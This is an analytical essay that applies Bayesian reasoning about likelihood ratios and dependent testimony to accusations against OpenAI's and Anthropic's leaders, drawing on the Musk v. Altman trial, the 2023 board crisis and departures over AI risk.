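Lawyers argue for their clients whatever the facts are, so their arguments have a likelihood ratio close to 1. So does the number of claims in a complaint. Musk originally made 26 claims, and by early April only four were still due for trial against OpenAI and its executives. When Altman testified in May, Ruwitch listed two, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The list no longer included two fraud claims, which had the most to do with lying. A forecaster shouldn't read much into the dropped claims either. The judge had dismissed three of the 26, for example, because Musk had no standing to sue on the charity's behalf, which has no bearing on whether they were true.

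The lawsuit was more useful for the evidence it forced out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described emails, diary entries and sometimes embarrassing text messages. The people who wrote these messages had their own motives, but they weren't writing for a jury. Some of the messages appeared to show that Musk had tried to recruit OpenAI's staff while he was still on its board. Others appeared to show that Shivon Zilis, a later board member and the mother of four of his children, kept him informed after he left.

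Cross-examination also produced answers that hurt the witness. Musk testified that he knew about early discussions of a for-profit OpenAI but had not read the "fine print", according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026). This admission damaged his case because OpenAI's main defence was that he had known enough to sue earlier. He added that Altman had reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. His admission is much more credible than his claim about Altman's reassurance, which helped his case and depends on his word.

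Some awkward answers are uninformative because almost any honest person would have to give them. For example, when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times when he did not.

Even genuine documents reach the public through lawyers who choose which lines to quote. Musk's January filing said he had insisted OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published fuller notes of the 2017 call that the filing quoted. They show Musk asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is legally a company. The words quoted in the filing described the for-profit structure he was helping to plan.

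The fuller record wasn't flattering to OpenAI either. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI says Brockman was worrying about what would happen if he and Sutskever accepted Musk's terms and later went back on them, and that they never accepted. The surrounding entries allow this reading, but it comes from a defendant interpreting its own president's journal.

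A damaging quotation is weaker evidence if lawyers searched for it, even when they quote it in context. Suppose that one in 10,000 messages from an honest executive reads like an admission of dishonesty, compared with one in 2,000 from a dishonest executive. If a message picked at random read that way, its likelihood ratio would be 5. But if lawyers read 20,000 messages from each executive, they will find at least one bad line from the honest executive 86 percent of the time, and from the dishonest one practically always. Finding one therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The number of bad lines is more informative, since the lawyers should find about two from the honest executive and ten from the dishonest one.

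### A rumour that failed

Outside court, rivals can spread accusations anonymously and without having to prove them. Farrow and Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that intermediaries directly connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, had circulated dozens of pages of opposition research on Altman. The files covered shell companies and the contact details of people close to Altman, and one intermediary claimed that someone was tracking Altman's flights.

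People at several rival companies and investment firms also passed Farrow and Marantz a grave rumour about Altman, which he denied. The reporters spent months checking it, conducted dozens of interviews, found no evidence for it and concluded that it appeared to be untrue.

An investigation that finds nothing can lower the probability of a claim by more than the accusation raised it. Suppose an investigation like this one would find support for a true accusation 70 percent of the time and for a false one 5 percent of the time. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. Multiplying this by 1.5, the ratio for a rival's accusation in the biased-witness model, gives about 0.47, so a reader who has heard both the accusation and the result should think the claim less likely than before hearing either.

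The result is more convincing because the reporters' article was highly critical of Altman, and evidence for the rumour would have made it a much bigger story. Their magazine's owner, Condé Nast, has a content agreement with OpenAI, but the magazine still published the rest of the article.

This failure should lower a forecaster's trust in the people who spread the rumour, including on other subjects. It shouldn't count against Sutskever or Toner, whose complaints were about how Altman dealt with his board and colleagues. It also doesn't show who started the rumour. Altman told the reporters he assumed that a competitor was trying to taint the jury in his upcoming cases. He may be right, but that is also an accusation by an interested party.

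### Musk's bid for control

Altman's own accusation against a rival fared better. He testified that Musk had insisted on complete control of the for-profit company the founders were planning in 2017. Musk said he wanted it only in the early days, but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also testified that Musk first suggested 90 percent of the equity for himself, then softened but always wanted a majority, DW reported.

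Musk confirmed the core of Altman's account, that he had asked for control of OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* reports that he acknowledged under oath that the founders had considered giving him majority control, and said "initial control would make sense" because he was providing almost all the money. PBS reported that he also testified to having sought four of seven board seats. In an email of 13 September 2017, he had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, which would leave him with a quarter of the influence. Because Musk admits he asked for control, Altman's motive for saying so no longer matters.

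Other parts of the accusation still rest mainly on Altman's word. In a message that September, Zilis put the stake Musk wanted at 50 to 60 percent, which supports the claim about a majority but neither confirms nor rules out an opening figure of 90 percent. Altman also believed that Musk would have kept control in the long term. His reason, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, was that in his experience the leaders of successful startups rarely give up power. This is a reasonable generalisation about founders, but Altman didn't observe it in Musk.

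Sutskever and Brockman had made the same prediction on 20 September 2017, in an email to Musk and Altman titled "Honest Thoughts". They warned Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and said it was a bad idea to create a structure "where you could become a dictator if ...". They accepted that he did not then intend to keep such control, but feared he would change his mind as the company made progress. They cited his wish to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

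This email is better evidence than Altman's testimony because the people who sent it risked a great deal. They wrote that they had been afraid to raise their concerns, and that they would give up equity and make themselves easy to fire if that let them work with Musk. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. They were negotiating with him and so had a stake in the outcome, but inventing the objection would have been a risky tactic.

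They also criticized Altman in the email. They praised him for standing his ground on control, but said they couldn't fully trust his judgment and didn't understand why he wanted the chief executive's title so badly. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* noted that they also questioned whether "political goals" motivated him. Two days later Zilis, a close associate of Musk, wrote that Altman had admitted he had "lost a lot of trust with Greg and Ilya", as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reported. Anyone who counts the email against Musk should also count its criticisms against Altman. They are weaker evidence, though, because they were complaints that his stated reasons kept changing, not accusations of a particular lie.

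### Accusations against Anthropic's leaders

The best-documented attack on Anthropic by an opposing party came from the US government. In February 2026, as Farrow and Marantz recount, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until a Friday afternoon to drop Anthropic's bans on military use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Amodei refused. Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and did so days later. The government had previously kept that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

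The label implies that Anthropic endangers national security, but the Pentagon had been using its AI in the most classified settings and had awarded it a $200 million contract the year before. The ultimatum suggests that Hegseth would have dropped the matter if Amodei had agreed to his terms. If so, the designation was a response to the refusal and is hardly evidence of a security risk. It does show that Amodei refused, but nobody disputes that. Some people will see the refusal as a check on the government and others as a company dictating to it, but neither view depends on Hegseth's accusation.

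Altman had made a more personal accusation before the Amodeis left OpenAI. According to Dario Amodei's notes, which Farrow and Marantz reviewed, Altman told him and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had reported them for plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying anything. Altman now says he accused them only of "political behavior".

The executive's denial doesn't settle the matter, because somebody who had secretly informed on two colleagues might well deny it to their faces. If there was a 50% chance that he would deny it after telling Altman, his denial only halves the odds that he told him. The accusation is weakened more by Altman, its only known source, no longer standing behind it in its strong form. The Amodeis' departure to start a competitor doesn't show that they had tried to take over OpenAI. The accusation should therefore barely raise the estimated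 probability that they would attempt a power grab.

The story also includes an accusation against Altman, that he invented the report and then denied having mentioned it. Most of that comes from the Amodeis, who now compete with him, so it should be discounted too. His partial admission supports the claim that a confrontation took place, but not their version of what he said.

### When competition brings out the truth

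Courts in the United States rely on the idea that the truth will come out if two opposed parties each present their best evidence. In 1986, the economists Milgrom and Roberts examined this idea in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, using a model of a decision maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. In their model, these people can withhold what they know, but they can't lie, because anything they report is verifiable.

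They found that a sophisticated listener may not need competition. Suppose that a chief executive's record of candour has one of five equally likely grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and that he can either prove his grade or say nothing. If listeners assume that a silent executive is average, those with grades 4 and 5 will prove theirs. Listeners who realise this will assume that the silent ones average 2, so an executive with grade 3 will speak up, and then one with grade 2. Only the worst executive gains nothing by speaking, so listeners can infer his grade from his silence. But this works only if listeners know that he has the evidence and which way he would like to mislead them.

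Competition between parties does not generally ensure that less sophisticated or less well-informed listeners reach the right conclusion, because every party may want to hide the same fact. It can still work if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because some party then stands to lose from any wrong conclusion and can produce the evidence to correct it.

*Musk v. Altman* came closest to these conditions on the events of 2017. There were messages to check, each side could demand the other's files, and most evidence that helped one side hurt the other. Together, the two sides showed that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his initial control, and that Brockman and Sutskever still wanted a for-profit after he failed to get one on those terms. Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to look for a plain written admission of fraud, so their failure to produce one is modest evidence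 that the files they could search contained none.

The conditions do not hold for much of what a forecaster wants to know. The model does not cover rumours, because people who spread them can lie. It also does not cover much of the testimony about Altman's habits, which concerns unrecorded conversations. Musk left the board in 2018 and has little first-hand knowledge of how Altman has treated colleagues since, so his lawyers had to rely on former insiders. The trial also ended without a judgment on the underlying accusations, because the jury decided only whether Musk had sued in time, as The Decoder reported.

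The two men's interests are only partly opposed on the question of power grabs. Each gains from evidence that the other wants too much control. But both run companies trying to build very powerful AI, so neither gains from evidence that anyone in that position could abuse it or that outsiders should be able to stop him. Axios observed that neither side had offered a reassuring account of how to govern AI. The trial produced a lot of evidence about how much control Musk wanted in 2017, but very little about what would prevent either man from misusing the control he has now.

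## What do removed directors and departed colleagues add?

The most useful testimony about how Altman ran OpenAI after Musk left comes from former directors Toner, McCauley and Sutskever and former technology chief Murati. All four worked with Altman until at least 2023, so they had good opportunities to observe him, but they also had reasons to slant what they said.

| Witness | Main allegation | What the witness saw directly | Reasons to accuse Altman | Reasons to hold back |
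|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | He kept the board uninformed and resisted oversight | What he told the board and what he left out | She lost her seat, has to defend her vote, and had quarrelled with him over a paper | She drew attacks from his allies, but had no known money at stake |
| Tasha McCauley | He lied, resisted oversight and caused repeated crises | His dealings with the board over five years | She gave up her seat and has to defend her vote | As for Toner |
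| Ilya Sutskever | He habitually lied and set executives against each other | Conflicting promises about how OpenAI would be run | He felt undermined, and now runs a competitor | He owns about $7 billion of OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers |
| Mira Murati | He told different people opposite things and once lied to her about a safety review | Her own conversations with him | She now runs a competitor and has to explain her part in the dismissal | In 2023 he was her boss |

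### Toner and McCauley

Toner testified by video that Altman did not give directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products (Local News Matters, 2026). In her best-known example, she learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She said she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", and concluded that Altman did not want to help it oversee him.

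A director is a very good witness to a failure to tell the board about a launch, because she knows what the board heard. Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the entire board had complained about the launch. She is close to Musk, but a single email telling the board in advance would have refuted both women.

Toner couldn't observe why Altman hadn't told the board in advance about ChatGPT. OpenAI released it as a research preview, and many staff did not expect it to attract much attention. If Altman shared that view, he might not have thought to mention the release. The episode is therefore strong evidence that the board was badly informed, but weaker evidence that Altman meant to deceive it.

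Toner gave a more serious example in a 2024 podcast. She said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI has said that the ownership was temporary and that he stood to gain nothing from it. Even if that is right, directors needed to know about the ownership to judge his independence for themselves.

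Toner's vote to dismiss Altman drew heavy criticism, so she has an obvious interest in showing that he deserved to be dismissed. They had also clashed a month earlier, in October 2023, over a paper she co-authored that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safety measures. Altman told her the paper concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever recalled in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that the paper praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported removing her.

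McCauley gave evidence about the same quarrel. Altman had misrepresented to another director whether McCauley wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. McCauley knew what she had wanted, but she depended on the other director for what Altman had said, so the accusation is only as reliable as that director's memory. In December 2023 Charles Duhigg reported in *The New Yorker* that Altman, according to a person familiar with his view, accepted that he had been ham-fisted in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board.

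If Toner turned against Altman because he had lied to her colleagues to get rid of her, her hostility is evidence against him. But she might have resented him just as much for objecting honestly to her paper.

McCauley's motive is less complicated. She joined the board in November 2018 and testified that she was then "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure, as Piedmont Exedra reported. By 2023 the directors had "buckets of concerns" and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also has a decision to defend, but nothing suggests she began with a grudge. Some of her testimony was second-hand, including reports of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty, and deserves less weight than her account of what she witnessed.

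OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Toner had another motive, which was that she favoured Anthropic. The lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and its link to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei. Sutskever also testified that on the weekend after the dismissal, the board spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which they would have taken over OpenAI. He recalled that Toner supported the merger more than any other director, though he didn't know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach.

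Toner wrote that she had not brought about the call with Anthropic, and she disputed Sutskever's recollection that other directors supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. But she testified that making Dario Amodei chief executive was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*. She may have been open to Amodei without favouring a merger, or she and Sutskever may remember the call differently.

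The merger talks are poor evidence that the directors dismissed Altman to help Anthropic. Sutskever said the talks took place after the dismissal, when the directors urgently needed a way to keep OpenAI going, and ended quickly because of practical obstacles. He had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, yet he was very unhappy about the proposed merger. Evidence that Toner had discussed a merger with Anthropic before the vote would make the theory much more plausible.

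A more general objection is that Toner removed Altman because of her beliefs about AI risk. Fortune (2023) reported that she denied the directors wanted to slow OpenAI down and said the decision was about their ability to supervise it. But Sutskever recalled that when executives warned her that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, she replied that this would be consistent with its mission. Someone with that view might dismiss a chief executive for less serious reasons than most directors would. The view might also affect how she interpreted his silences, but it gives her little reason to invent them.

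### Sutskever

Sutskever had good financial reason to protect OpenAI and to fear a win for Musk. He testified that his stake was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). A 1 percent fall in OpenAI's value would have cost him about $70 million. In his deposition, he said OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, because he didn't know who else would be.

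On the other hand, Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which competes with it for researchers and investors. That gives him a reason to damage Altman, and somebody with billions of dollars may not care much about losing some of it. But this rivalry can't explain his original accusation, because he wrote his memo while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist.

Sutskever's state of mind in 2023 matters more than his finances in 2026. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it unfeasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After he raised his concerns with the independent directors, one or more of them asked for supporting screenshots, and he produced a 52-page memo. He sent it in a disappearing format because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman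 knew about the discussions with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

He may have waited because he was afraid of Altman. But he had wanted Altman gone for a year, which gave him time to collect evidence selectively, so a forecaster shouldn't give much weight to the memo's length. The memo's value depends on the individual incidents it describes, and much of the material came from Murati.

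Sutskever was directly involved in at least one incident. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had perceived this as lying, his own lawyer objected and he gave no answer. It was a good question, because an executive who dislikes conflict may tell two people different things without planning to deceive either. Sutskever was also a party to this dispute, and in the memo he accused Altman of undermining him and pitting Pachocki against him.

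Sutskever's reversal is good evidence that he thought Altman's dismissal had gone badly, but it does little to show whether the allegations were true. He changed sides within days, said he regretted taking part in the board's actions and voted to bring Altman back. He explained in his deposition that he thought OpenAI would be destroyed otherwise, and he also called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. He could believe all of this and still think that Altman had lied to him, and at trial he confirmed what he had written.

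### Murati

Murati made the most specific accusation. She testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the company's safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She also complained that Altman had a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

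Some of her other answers are less useful. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, lawyers asked whether she had perceived Altman as candid with her by the autumn of 2023, and she replied "Not always". That answer does little to distinguish Altman from other leaders, because most people could say the same about most of their bosses.

Murati supplied evidence against Altman in 2023, when she worked for him. She left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so her later interests can't have motivated the evidence. She became interim chief executive when the board dismissed him, which might suggest ambition, but she used that position to try to get him back.

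Her 2026 testimony was also more restrained than one would expect from a rival trying to do as much damage as possible. She called her criticism "completely management related" and confirmed that she had wanted Altman to stay. The confirmation is weak evidence of restraint, since this was already well known. But she limited her complaint to management when she could easily have called Altman a danger to the world.

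Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. She backed Altman's return for those reasons, not because she had decided he was honest. She said that after he came back, he still put off difficult decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. Altman has offered a milder explanation of the same behaviour, telling reporters he used to be too much of a "conflict avoider".

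Murati's account of her own role needs more caution. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that trial evidence showed she had privately supported the board's decision while talking to Altman about his possible return. Fortune reported that when Altman messaged her to ask whether things were going well or badly, she answered, "Sam this is very bad". *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports Toner's description of Murati as waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the one deciding it. It also reports that Murati told a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have collapsed if she had not acted quickly.

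Murati has an interest in saying that she was right both to criticise Altman and to rescue him, so a forecaster has reason to doubt her account of her own motives. That interest matters less for her account of what Altman told her about the safety review, because another executive could confirm or deny it.

Speaking up may also have had bad consequences. After she left, the investor Josh Kushner, an ally of Altman, reportedly told her on the phone that he was "concerned about" her reputation and that former colleagues saw her as an enemy. Kushner's representative said this account left out context, and Altman said he had not known about the call. Some critics will keep quiet if they expect such calls.

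### The staff who wanted Altman back

The largest body of testimony in Altman's favour is a November 2023 letter in which more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and he returned. Murati testified that staff organised it themselves, without Microsoft, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*. Ninety percent of a company's staff would probably not do this for a chief executive they despised.

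The signatories had other reasons to want him back, though. OpenAI was about to close a deal, led by Kushner's firm Thrive, that valued the company at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. Thrive put the deal on hold after the dismissal and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Microsoft had offered jobs to anyone who left, so threatening to resign carried little risk. Colleagues also sent pleading messages to some who hesitated.

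Few of the signatories could have known whether Altman had misled the board. They didn't attend board meetings, and the directors had refused to give details. In the letter, the employees mostly attacked the board's competence and complained that it had produced no written evidence. An employee could agree with all of it without having an opinion of Altman's honesty.

Murati and Sutskever both signed the employee letter calling for Altman's reinstatement, though they had supplied much of the evidence against him and, by their own later accounts, had not changed their minds about it. If his main accusers could sign, a signature is weak evidence that he was honest.

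Suppose that under these conditions, staff would produce such a letter 60 percent of the time for an honest chief executive and 40 percent of the time for one who habitually misled his colleagues. The letter would lower a 10 percent probability of habitual dishonesty to about 7 percent. The 60-to-40 ratio applies once to the whole letter rather than to each of the 700 signatures, because everyone who signed faced the same threat to the company and the same share sale.

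Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director, defended Altman by telling reporters that he was "not this Machiavellian villain" but someone able to convince himself of the shifting claims in his own sales pitches, to the point of "fecklessness". She was also scathing about the directors who tried to hold him to account, describing the board as junior players who had "never done anything".

Yoon defends Altman by doubting that he intends to deceive people, but concedes that he says things that aren't true. This weakens the charge that he lies, but does less to answer the charge that he isn't candid, because a director can't do her job with false information even if the person supplying it believes it. Yoon's account may lower the probability that he is secretly planning a power grab, though a man who believes his own changing story could also come to believe that he ought to be in charge.

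### Who has not spoken

Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and then kept his seat on the board. He saw the same evidence as the other three directors and, unlike them, had no lost position to explain, but he has said much less in public. He may have said little because he decided that the allegations were exaggerated, or because he thought he could do more about them by staying on the board.

OpenAI also gave departing employees a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that they had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned.

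Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. He said that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Few people would give up that much money to stay free to say something they didn't believe, so his refusal shows that he was sincere. But his main complaint was that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, which is a different charge from lying.

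The agreements also led to a direct dispute about Altman's honesty. After Piper's first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said of the provision, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." *Vox* then published company documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove he knew, but it makes his denial harder to believe because the provision affected nearly everyone who worked for him.

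That month, OpenAI dropped the threat to equity and released most former employees from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his shares. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that former staff were free to disclose the terms and to raise safety concerns. So for earlier years at both companies, a forecaster can't assume that a former employee who stayed silent had no concerns.

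Current law protects some critics but not most of those in this section. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the Act covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company.

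This Act does not protect an employee or director who tells a journalist that the chief executive lies to his colleagues. Other laws protect workers who report illegal conduct, but misleading a colleague is often legal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, has a wider scope and would stop companies from using contracts to make staff give up its protections. But it is meant for people who report security weaknesses, dangers and legal violations, so someone whose complaint is about character would still need courage or money to speak without legal protection.

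Staff seem reluctant to attach their names even to general statements. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 people who had signed a public statement by employees of AI companies by late July 2026, and 267 of them, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Accusing one's own chief executive is much riskier, so presumably a smaller share would do it by name.

### Why the number of accusers tells a forecaster little

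People often argue that so many former colleagues can't all be wrong about Altman. To test this, a forecaster has to ask how many accusers an honest leader in his position would have. Suppose that such a leader would attract 4 public accusers on average and a dishonest one 12. If accusers come forward independently of one another, the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of separate events. When the average is m, the probability of seeing exactly n accusers is:

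mⁿ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ n!

Here e is about 2.718, and n! means n multiplied by every whole number below it. For these two averages, that gives:

likelihood ratio = (12/4)ⁿ × e⁻⁽¹²⁻⁴⁾ = 3ⁿ ÷ 2,981

An honest leader would have exactly 8 accusers about 3 percent of the time, and a dishonest one about 6.6 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.2 (6,561/2,981). That raises a 10 percent prior probability of dishonesty to about 20 percent. Eight accusers sounds worse than this because most people compare it with none, but even the honest leader in this example would usually have several.

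The result also depends heavily on a number nobody has measured:

| Average number of accusers for an honest leader | Likelihood ratio from seeing 8, if a dishonest leader averages 12 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 |

If honest leaders in this position attract 6 accusers on average, 8 is slightly reassuring. An average of 6 may not be too high for Altman, because thousands of people have worked for him, several former colleagues run competing companies, and one team of reporters interviewed more than a hundred people about him. Few chief executives receive that much attention, so the number of accusers they attract is a poor guide to how many an honest Altman would attract.

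Exit agreements make a low count harder to interpret. In the original example, hearing from nobody would favour honesty by nearly 3,000 to 1. If the agreements silenced three quarters of accusers, whether or not the leader was honest, the average number heard from would fall to 1 for an honest leader and 3 for a dishonest one. Hearing from nobody would then favour honesty by only about 7 to 1. The figure of 3,000 is too high even without exit agreements, because it is calculated as if accusers didn't encourage one another, and real accusers do.

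Counting accusers also gives each one the same weight. Murati's report of what Altman told her about a safety review counts as much as a vague remark from somebody who barely knew him. A forecaster learns more by asking what each accuser saw or heard.

### Departures over risk

Some people who leave AI companies in protest don't accuse anyone of lying. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified for Musk that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. She left in 2024 after OpenAI dissolved her team. Her testimony supports the claim that OpenAI's priorities changed, which is separate from whether Altman misled anyone about the change.

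Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there, and that 100 million people saw his posts about it. The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026) reports that he accused AI companies of rushing recklessly to build self-improving systems that could threaten human survival. This is a very serious charge against Anthropic's leaders, but it concerns their judgement.

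Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company itself acknowledges that it lacks a clear plan for controlling superintelligent AI, The Straits Times reported. Hubinger's reply would be damaging evidence about the candour of Anthropic's leaders if they had told people otherwise. Coxon and his former employers seem to agree about much of the danger but disagree about whether to go ahead anyway.

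Anthropic's abandoned pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks is closer to a question of honesty. Its leaders lied if they made the pledge without intending to keep it, but not if they meant it and later broke it openly. Coxon's resignation can't settle which happened, but messages from when they made the pledge might.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is harder to classify. He led the writing of its safety reports, and by early October 2026 he had quit and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson was unusually well placed to know whether the published reports matched what the company had found. If he said its leaders had knowingly published a false report, the accusation would deserve a lot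 of weight, partly because it would reflect badly on his own work. But "broken" could also describe a culture where deadlines override testing and nobody lies about the results.

Both resignations have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for whether a leader habitually deceives people, because researchers who think AI may kill everyone would leave an honest company too. The resignations should count for more in an estimate of whether these companies will cause an accident.

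Hubinger's reply publicly agreed with a departing critic while he still worked at Anthropic. If other staff feel equally free to speak, the lack of accusations that the Amodeis lie to colleagues is better evidence of their honesty than the same silence would have been at OpenAI before May 2024.

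## How many of the accounts are independent?

Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were exchanging information about Altman in the autumn of 2023, so a forecaster has to work out how much each of their accounts depends on the others.

Two accounts are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, hearing one doesn't change the probability of hearing the other. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* splits this into two conditions. If the claim is true, learning that one person believes it must not change the probability that the other does, and the same must hold if the claim is false.

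We have to judge independence with the truth held fixed, because accurate witnesses tend to agree anyway. Two strangers who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly five times out of six will agree about 72 percent of the time, mostly because both are usually right. Agreement is a sign of dependence only when it is more frequent than the witnesses' accuracy explains, and the usual sign of this is that they make the same mistakes.

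### Three accusations, or one accusation three times

Suppose a forecaster assigns a prior probability of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that a chief executive habitually misleads colleagues. Three colleagues then accuse him, and each accusation on its own has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the accusations are independent, the ratios multiply to 64, which raises the odds to 64 to 4, or 94 percent. If two colleagues are only repeating the third, the ratio of 4 applies once, and the probability rises to 50 percent.

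Bovens and Hartmann give a formula that covers any number of independent reports of the same claim from equally reliable sources. If h is the prior and x is the chance of a false report divided by the chance of a true one, then after n reports the probability is:

h ÷ [h + (1 − h) × xⁿ]

Here x is 1/4. Because each new report multiplies the remaining doubt by x again, the formula gives 99.6 percent after only five accusations.

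Most real cases fall between full independence and pure repetition. Suppose each of three colleagues, judging alone, would accuse a habitual misleader with probability 0.8 and an honest executive with probability 0.2. After the first one speaks up, each of the other two repeats the accusation without thinking half the time and otherwise judges independently. Each then joins in with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the accusation is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The first accusation multiplies the odds that the executive is a habitual misleader by 4, but each later one multiplies them by only 1.5. Together, the three multiply the odds by 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, which raises an initial probability of 20 percent to 69 percent.

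| How often each later accuser just repeats the original one | Ratio of each later accusation | Combined ratio of all three | A prior of 20 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 4 | 50 percent |
| Half the time | 1.5 | 9 | 69 percent |
| One time in ten | 2.9 | 34 | 90 percent |
| Never | 4 | 64 | 94 percent |

Accounts can also be dependent when the people giving them have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Their millions of verdicts are no better evidence than one, because when the method fails, it fails for all of them. Colleagues who have all come to regard any change of plan as a lie would likewise make the same mistakes.

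Some kinds of dependence make agreement stronger evidence. In another of Barnett's examples, two people are each right five times out of six but disagree as often as their accuracy allows, so they never make the same mistake. When they agree, they must be right. Real people never disagree that consistently, but a forecaster should still give more weight to agreement between habitual opponents than to agreement between friends.

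### Goldman's followers

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice who hears two experts disagree should side with the one more experts agree with. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard him gets no further evidence by polling them.

Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. If A is the original accusation and B is a second person's agreement with it, then:

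ratio of A and B together = ratio of A × [chance of B given A, if the claim is true ÷ chance of B given A, if it is false]

A blind follower is certain to agree with an accusation whether it is true or false, so the part in square brackets is 1. It is also 1 for somebody who agrees only 40 percent of the time, as long as he is equally likely to agree with a true accusation and a false one. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of the original source.

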